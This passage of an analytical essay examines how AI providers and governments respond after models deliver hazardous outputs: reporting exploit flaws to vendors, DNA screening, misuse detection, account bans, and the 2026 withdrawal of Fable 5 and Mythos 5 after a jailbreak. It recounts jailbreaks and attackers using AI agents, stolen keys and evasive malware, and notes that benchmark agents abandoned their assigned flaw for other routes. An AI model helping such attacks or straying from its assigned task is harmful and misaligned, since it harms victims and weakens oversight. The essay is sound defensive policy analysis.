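The software vendor may not know about the flaw that an AI-written exploit uses, and it cannot write a patch until someone reports the flaw or attacks reveal it. The AI provider usually has a stored copy of the exploit it delivered, so it can send the vendor the details privately as soon as a reviewer recognises the misuse.

In the earlier example of 1,000 successful attacks a month, suppose the vendor needs a month to write a patch. If the provider alerts the vendor almost immediately, attackers succeed 1,000 times during that month and about 2,000 more times while people update, for a total of about 3,000. If the vendor instead discovers the flaw after six months of attacks, the total is about 9,000. Closing the user's account changes neither total. The two days the provider took to recognise the misuse matter little compared with the six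 months saved.

A provider is also in a better position than the NSA or Williams's employer, because it normally has no operational use for the exploit and loses nothing when a patch makes it worthless. It may not need to be sure that the user is malicious, since a real flaw needs fixing either way. However, a legitimate security researcher may be preparing to report the same flaw and may not want the provider to report it first. Asking the user would resolve this in most cases, but it would tip off a real attacker.

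It can be hard to tell from the logs which flaw an exploit uses. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret value on 210 tasks but used the flaw it had been given on only 120. On the other 90 it succeeded another way, often through a more useful flaw it found nearby. In rarer cases, agents abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and searched the software for another. A provider that read only the user's request could therefore report the wrong flaw. To identify the right one, it would have to examine the agent's whole session and preferably run the finished exploit in an isolated copy of the software.

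This approach fails when the provider has no logs, as when a business customer has arranged for the provider not to keep any. It also does little for products whose makers have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates. Owners of those products can disconnect or replace the device, or turn off the vulnerable feature.

### When the patch reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what the vendor repaired and then attack people who have not updated. Google's security company Mandiant put the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023.

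For open-source software, the danger can begin even earlier, because developers publish the corrected code before users receive it in an update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox. The model GLM 5.3 turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. During this gap, even users who install every update immediately are exposed.

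GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so no provider has an account to close or logs to search. A public fix can increase the number of attacks before it reduces the number of vulnerable machines. The remaining remedy is to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and releasing the update. Developers can publish sensitive fixes closer to the release date and ship urgent updates sooner.

AI also helps defenders find flaws first. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated a patch for each, for $1.2 million. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. The cost was about $1,270 per flaw, close to what Lee's exploits cost, although the two figures cover different kinds of work.

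OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly. But a generated patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it, Linux distributors include it and machine owners install it. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works. Defenders have an advantage when they find a flaw before any attacker does, but that advantage is much smaller when both start on the same day.

### What defenders learn from leaks

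Some security researchers welcome the publication of exploits because defenders can study them too. A working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, which can persuade a slow vendor to fix it and reluctant owners to install the update. Makers of security software can also use it to learn to recognise attacks. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that exploit-writing models can help defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

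Coruna supports part of this argument. Google had seen only fragments of the kit until the Chinese criminals spread it across many websites, and in one place they deployed a version with its internal labels still readable. This careless and widespread use gave Google the complete set of exploits, which a more discreet owner might have kept hidden for longer.

DarkSword suggests that most of the benefit does not require publication. Google captured the exploits, reported the flaws privately and waited for Apple to finish the patches. Apple had already fixed the flaws when the newer version reached GitHub, so it probably learned little from the leak. Independent researchers gained some material to study, but so did criminals who had been unable to buy the tool. Publication is easier to justify when a vendor has ignored a private report. If a hosted model produced the exploit, the provider can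 usually report the flaw privately from its own records, without waiting for the code to leak.

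## Biological and chemical knowledge, which no patch can fix

Nobody can protect people as quickly as a vendor can patch machines. If someone learns how to spread a disease, defenders have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. Supply chains are also slow to change because they run through many companies under different national laws, and equipment that a laboratory has already bought stays in use for years.

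Dangerous biological knowledge can become more dangerous over time as laboratory tools get cheaper. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, therefore advise scientists to judge a finding by both its present and likely future hazard. A virus's published genome, for example, became more hazardous once laboratories could build viruses from synthetic DNA. Suppose a project needs $1 million of laboratory work and the price halves every two years. After ten years the same work costs about $31,000, so many more people can afford to follow the same instructions. A hazard can also shrink, for instance if governments stockpile an effective treatment.

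### Four decisions about publication

Publishing a paper also delivers information, and scientists have several times had to decide whether to publish a finding that someone might misuse.

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. The Australian government decided that publication was safer, because another group might otherwise create a more dangerous virus by accident. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox, which kills 30% of the people it infects, could only endanger society.

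Another group at the same institution thought that the result was predictable and that the researchers should not have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, the researchers could have prevented the hazard before there was anything to publish. But some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

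The next dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, with laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. The US government funded the work and could have reviewed the plans beforehand, but its biosecurity advisory board considered the work only after the scientists had submitted their papers. The board recommended against publication, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls, but both papers appeared in 2012.

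Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild strains. H5N1 had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections by 2018, so a natural strain that spread easily between people could be catastrophic. Opponents feared that the published sequences would make it much easier for someone to create such a strain deliberately. Lewis and colleagues describe nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case, because the secrecy that hinders people who would misuse the virus also makes the natural virus harder to monitor.

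Banning the papers would not have kept the general result secret, because Fouchier had already announced it in Malta. In Bostrom's terms, the board could no longer contain the idea hazard, only the data hazard. Governments later adopted policies for vetting some proposals before funding them, when a refusal could still prevent both hazards.

In 2018 another team published a paper on building the horsepox virus, another relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had bought. The team presented the virus as a possible vaccine, and nobody disputed that the work was physically harmless. Specialists knew that other scientists had already assembled much larger genomes, so they learned little from the paper about what was possible. Critics thought the benefits did not justify the risk, and Esvelt points out that people who would never have worked out the implications from the technical literature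 learned them from news coverage. According to Lewis and colleagues, this kind of attention had mattered before, when American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme.

The journal could have stopped the horsepox paper, but Esvelt thinks it would have been better to intervene before the experiment. Outside experts could have reviewed the plan in confidence and suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as working with a virus that has no especially deadly relative.

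These three cases favour early caution, but a fourth shows that caution can have drawbacks. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Because no antitoxin was available, the journal agreed to their request to publish without the genetic sequence, which was the most hazardous data.

Withholding the sequence also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained the strain, they found that the toxin resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, which contradicted the original report. Their paper appeared in print in 2016. In the meantime, doctors and officials had reason to fear that the toxin was untreatable, although a treatment already existed.

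This is a strong reason not to treat secrecy as automatically safe. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure may have been better in this case, partly because even a very lethal toxin is hard to spread to many people. They set a higher bar for disclosing findings such as the mousepox result, where the worst case is a pandemic. The toxin case also supports sharing with capable laboratories more than publishing to everyone, since a few laboratories were enough to find the error. The discoverers could still release the sequence if withholding it proved to be a mistake, but they could not have withdrawn it once it was published.

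### What stands between knowledge and harm

A reader of these papers would still need materials, equipment, money, time and hands-on skill to cause harm, so information that is useless to a lone terrorist can be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state. Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. A text answer from an AI model conveys it poorly, but a model can explain why an attempt failed and suggest what to try next.

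Written tests suggested that this help might be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

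The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and the staff who assessed their results did not know which group each person was in.

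Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some measures of partial progress, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

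The main result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only nine people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also removed some real obstacles by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps into one project.

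The models were also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and used them. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, though those 29 may simply have been the most able participants. Still, the models had often given bad advice on a question that needed no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

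Other evidence suggests that models can help more than the trial found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that on work done entirely on a computer, novices with models beat novices with only the internet and sometimes beat experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), puts the improvement in accuracy over the internet group at about fourfold and concludes that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks.

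Newer models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real experiments and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 40% of the criteria. One-sentence hints improved the answers, which suggests that a user who knows enough to ask the right question would get much more from these models than a beginner. Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, but did so in simulation (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The test therefore cannot establish how much the model would help a novice working with real equipment.

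Some biologists think people rely too much on the skill barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that misuse may require only the easier skills. The trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

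More skill increases the danger less than proportionally, because the other obstacles remain. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

The skill barrier may give an AI provider time to intervene. Participants with AI access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so a ban in the second week would have ended most of that help. It is less clear how much this would have hurt them, because those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. A banned user also keeps any skills they have already learned.

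### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories that work with synthetic DNA buy it from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening still works after an AI model has delivered a hazardous output, because the supplier can refuse to provide the DNA whether the customer got the design from a model, a journal or a colleague.

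Companies began screening voluntarily, and Esvelt estimated in 2018 that about 20% of the market went unscreened. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) explains that screening takes time and money, so careful companies risk losing customers to competitors that skip it. Esvelt proposed that governments pay half the price of screened DNA, which would make it cheaper than unscreened DNA. He estimated that this would cost about $500 million a year, when the United States alone was spending about $7 billion a year on biodefence.

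On 5 November 2026 the United States made screening compulsory for part of the market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. It does not bind researchers without federal funding or cover machines that laboratories already own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must do much of the work without a budget to match.

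In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urges Congress to extend the requirement to everyone else. Even the hoped-for pace is slow. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would be a large improvement, but a determined buyer would need only one supplier that does not screen.

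Screening software can also miss toxins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein scientist David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin and found that almost all the new versions passed suppliers' checks. This was a computer exercise, and nobody made the toxin. A biosecurity official at the US National Security Council saw their paper at a workshop and advised against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025).

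The researchers instead told a small group that could fix the problem, including DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the group spent ten months developing an update and distributing it to DNA suppliers worldwide. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the finding only after that, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The update greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

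The screening update took ten months, much longer than the day or so Microsoft needed to issue its emergency Windows XP patch, but it had to reach only the companies that check DNA orders. The update cannot protect a person from a toxin that someone has already made.

Wittmann and colleagues also tried to avoid the mistake in the botulinum case. They published their general findings but divided the underlying data and code into tiers by hazard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva, vets people who ask for the restricted material. This lets other scientists check the work without giving everyone access to it. But the vetting happens before a file is shared, and IBBIS cannot recall the file if an approved researcher later misuses or leaks it.

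Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave the updated tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They reported that two of the four still performed well without further changes, and that newer versions of the other two improved. They still expect such tools to become less effective as AI gets better at designing proteins that look unlike any known hazard. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly predicts that a free, automated screening system may keep the most dangerous agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken it.

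If an AI provider's model delivered a biological design that screening might miss, the provider could use the same approach and send the details privately to the makers of screening software, much as it could report a software flaw to a vendor. The user would keep the design, but the next supplier to receive an order based on it might recognise it.

### Controls on chemicals

Chemical weapons present a similar problem. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery AI model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Turning one of these molecules into a weapon still requires ingredients, equipment and a way to make it. Governments can restrict sales and exports of the ingredients and ask suppliers to report suspicious orders.

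The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Its lists determine which chemicals countries must declare and which sites inspectors visit, and these lists change slowly. After a Novichok nerve agent was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, an updated list covering such agents did not come into force until June 2020. The lists also cannot include a molecule that nobody has thought of, though controls on its ingredients may still apply. Much of the burden falls on legitimate companies, which need licences and records for chemicals that also go into ordinary products.

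### Vaccines and treatments

Medical countermeasures are the closest equivalent to a patch, because they make people less vulnerable no matter who holds the dangerous information. But they are much slower. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine 11 months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer.

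Delay is especially harmful when a disease is contagious. If ten people have a disease and the number of new cases doubles every week, there are about 10,000 new cases in the tenth week and, if nothing slows the spread, about 10 million in the twentieth. Countermeasures therefore do the most good when they exist before the outbreak. Governments can stockpile drugs and antitoxins for known threats, but they have to pay to store them and replace expired stock, possibly for decades, and may never use them.

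Hospital preparations and vaccine research also help against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. 王 reports that this is one reason Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, regards DNA screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

AI may shorten part of the process. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins designed to attach to influenza or the Covid-19 virus, which could lead to new treatments or help laboratories detect an outbreak. A computer can produce such a design quickly, but a new drug still has to pass safety trials, and factories have to make enough of it to protect a population.

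## How misuse is found, and what bans and withdrawals stop

A provider cannot warn a software vendor or a DNA supplier about a dangerous output until it knows it has delivered one. Finding out can take weeks or months, and sometimes an outsider finds out first.

### How providers find misuse

Detection usually starts with automated flags, because no provider could employ enough people to read every conversation. But few users are attackers, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are misusing it. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The provider has about 10,100 flagged accounts, and fewer than 1% belong to attackers. If its staff can review 500 accounts a day, they need about three weeks to check them all. They can start with the most suspicious accounts, but an attacker whose requests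 look ordinary will be near the end of the queue.

Some misuse consists almost entirely of ordinary-looking requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI report on people who used language models at each step of fraudulent job applications. A provider can learn little from one cover letter, but dozens in different names from the same account look suspicious.

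Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that works on this principle. It keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts across sessions and judges them together. They scored it by the chance that it rates a harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The larger monitoring model scored 0.71 when it judged prompts one at a time and 0.86 when it judged the user's history. The smaller model, which they had trained for the task, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The users were simulated, and every detector raised many more false alarms in harder versions of the test.

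Investigators also search for attackers without waiting for an alert. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), this is how the company found a Chinese hacker who had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations. It found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, an automated, privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations. Samples of that developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code, so even a same-day investigation would have been too late to stop it from spreading.

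Other cases begin with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic began its review after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

Misuse can also be found by luck. In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS described a hacker with little skill who had broken into at least 14 companies using two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He ran both agents on a hacked server whose owner happened to know the researchers. The owner gave them the hacker's working folder, which contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions. Ahmed (2026) reports in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that Claude flagged policy violations nine times and Codex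 once. Ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions probably gave the two providers little evidence to act on.

### Gaps in the records

Data-protection law limits how much of a user's history a provider can keep. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want their prompts deleted quickly, and a large store of private conversations would attract thieves.

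Anthropic moved towards longer storage in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this caused real difficulties with customers but let the company study and block jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

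Thirty days is still short compared with some campaigns. If a provider with only 30 days of records discovered a nine-month campaign on its last day, it could read about a ninth of what the attacker had received. It might be unable to tell a software vendor about an exploit the attacker received in the second month. Providers can keep flagged conversations for longer, but a campaign that went unnoticed for eight months will have few of them.

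A user's prompt history is also useless if the provider links it to the wrong person. Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can trace all of a user's prompts to that user. But in several of Anthropic's 2026 cases, attackers used API keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a model, with the use billed to the key's owner, so the attackers' requests appeared to come from legitimate businesses.

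### Documented cases and their lags

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic counted at least 17 potential victims in about a month. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

Anthropic banned the accounts but did not publish the date of the first intrusion or of the ban. The month of discovery is also unclear. The Hacker News (2025) dates the campaign to July, while Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company identified it in June.

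That later report concerns a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it identified them. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. It had apparently also handed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

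The table gives the timing that Anthropic has published for these and other cases.

| Case | Published timing | Not published | Harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group | Anthropic banned two accounts created on 22 October 2024 before they sent a prompt | – | None through Claude |
| Chinese hacker in Vietnam | Campaign lasted nine months | Dates of first misuse, detection and ban | Apparent breaches of telecoms companies and government databases |
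| British ransomware seller | Active on criminal forums from at least January 2025; Anthropic reported the ban in August | Dates of first use of Claude, detection and ban | Ransomware on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Data extortion | About a month of attacks; discovery in June or July 2025 | Dates of first misuse and ban | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Chinese espionage group | Detection in mid-September 2025; bans over the next ten days | Date of first misuse | A handful of breaches among about 30 targets |
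| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen API key | Dates of first misuse, detection and ban | Further attacks, including a breach of a French retail chain |
| French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | One month on stolen API keys | Exact dates of first misuse, detection and ban | At least 14 breaches among 42 targets |

None of the successful attacks has a complete set of public dates, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long detection took. The best available guide is the length of the campaign. Anthropic took up to ten days after detection to ban the espionage group.

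These lags are long compared with the attacks. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. A provider that recognised the misuse within a day would have been too late to stop the first attack but could have interrupted the second.

The published cases are also a poor sample. Anthropic publishes the ones it calls most notable and novel, which may have taken longer to find than routine misuse. But the sample also leaves out attackers whom no provider has noticed, and the time they have gone undetected is still growing.

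The largest set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both contributed to finding them. The analysis covers what the attackers did and how dangerous they were, but its main figures do not include how long each account had been active, so it does not help much with timing. It includes only accounts for which there was enough detail, so these too are only a subset of the bans.

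### What a ban ends and what it leaves

Attackers used 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) to develop malware, which they could keep after a ban. They used only 54 (6.5%) for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. A ban can interrupt that work partway through.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) notes that attackers increasingly use AI after they have broken in. Over the year, using it to identify accounts inside a victim's network became more common, while using it for phishing became less common. If the trend continues, bans that come within hours will interrupt more attacks in progress.

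When the model is running the operation, revoking access can halt much of it at once. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that had thirteen AI agents collecting material on a schedule, including from US military and government websites. Other agents looked for flaws in security products, and one of these workflows found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. A ban stops the agents, but the group keeps the exploits the agents have already written.

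A Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it. Without access to Claude, the group would have to do this itself or find a replacement, which would give defenders more time. But the malware already on victims' machines works without Claude. The group also used DarkSword, an iPhone exploit kit that leaked in March, which no AI provider could take away.

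In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware designed to rewrite its own code using Google's Gemini model. Cutting off such a program's access to Gemini stops the rewriting but does not remove the program from any computer it has already reached.

Stolen data is harder to deal with. Closing the French-speaking hacktivist's account did not undo what they had already done. They had taken an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, combined them with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, and published a search service where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. They had also tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring the old system would have brought the infection back.

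Attackers also keep what they have learned about using AI. Many of the groups in Anthropic's 2026 cases saved their instructions in files that the model read at the start of each session. They can adapt those files for another model. Newcomers can download public attack frameworks that do much of the same work.

### New accounts and other models

A banned attacker can try to return. Anthropic found that people running influence operations had switched between accounts and used foreign phone numbers to hide who they were. Stolen API keys make returning easier, because the attacker does not have to register. One group broke into an AI vendor's systems, took its keys and switched to them automatically. Fraudulent resellers buy stolen keys and replace each one as it runs out.

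A provider can cancel a stolen key, but the attacker may have several more, and the customer who owns the key also loses access until they install a new one. Customers can prevent theft more effectively by keeping their keys out of published code and apps, where thieves routinely look for them.

Providers also try to recognise returning attackers by their behaviour or the servers they use. This worked against the North Korean group in the table. Google and the security company Silent Push had already published some of the addresses the group used, and Anthropic's automated system banned two of its four accounts before they sent a prompt. The group abandoned the other two. But it continued its campaign without Claude, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

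A banned user may be able to switch to another company's model immediately. The hacker who broke into 14 companies was already using both Claude Code and Codex, so a ban by one provider would have left him with the other. Anthropic shares technical details of attacks with other companies, which may help them find the same people. No ban can stop an attacker from using an open-weight model that runs on their own computer.

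The model a banned user switches to may be worse, and some users depend heavily on AI help. In 2025, Anthropic investigated North Koreans in remote jobs at technology companies and found that they seemed unable to write basic code or professional messages without Claude. A ban therefore hurts them badly, but only until they find another model that is good enough.

### Warning victims and the police

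A provider can sometimes limit the damage by telling the victims. During the espionage investigation, Anthropic notified affected organisations as well as the authorities. An organisation that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and remove the attacker's hidden access. The old passwords then stop working for everyone who has them, including any team that received them from the original attacker, but the organisation can't recover documents the attackers have already copied.

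Unlike a provider, police can obtain warrants, seize servers and arrest people, and a provider's records may help them identify a suspect. These powers are much weaker against a hacker whose own government sponsors the attack. Anthropic mentioned no arrests in its accounts of the 2025 extortion and espionage campaigns.

Providers also have to decide when a case is serious enough to report. OpenAI's test for notifying the police, an imminent and credible risk to others, suits a threat of violence better than a gradual theft of data. But a much lower threshold would lead providers to report more innocent people. In the earlier example, a provider that sent every flagged account to the police would have reported about 10,000 innocent people to catch 90 attackers.

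### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government went much further than any ban on individual users and caused the withdrawal of two models worldwide.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

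At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) adds that the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

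CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the shutdown would happen and had in effect created a licensing system.

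The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government probably relied on export rules that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. He calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the model's weights never leave the provider's servers. Rozenshtein thinks the rules might cover some dangerous outputs as "technology". If so, any such output that Fable 5 sent abroad between 9 and 12 June had already been exported, and the order could stop only later ones.

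On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not do these things or if circumstances changed.

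### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told the news site Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but this rests on anonymous sources.

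Anthropic considered the finding minor. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could write the same demonstration exploit. According to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

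Anthropic's account has better public support, because Anthropic named the models it tested and other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government disclosed no specific threat. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers produced. A skilled attacker might have got more from Fable 5 with the same method, and Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger.

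The end of the dispute did not settle who was right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick credited two weeks of joint work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the department had reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The government could have lifted the controls because the classifier fixed a serious problem or because the problem was always small.

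### Why it was not a recall

The shutdown ended customers' access to the model, but they kept the three days of answers they had already received. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* called this a "recall" in its headline, and Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model". The word suggests that customers had something dangerous and returned it, but they never had the model itself.

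If the government was right about the danger, anyone who had used the jailbreak to obtain an exploit before the evening of 12 June still had it afterwards. The withdrawal could stop that person from getting more exploits and others from trying the method. It also gave government agencies nineteen days to fix their systems and gave Anthropic time to train the classifier. The classifier probably had the more lasting effect, because it kept blocking the method after the model returned. Anthropic could have trained it while Fable 5 was still running, but attackers could have used the jailbreak in the meantime.

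If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal prevented almost nothing, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday evening could have immediately asked Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for the same help.

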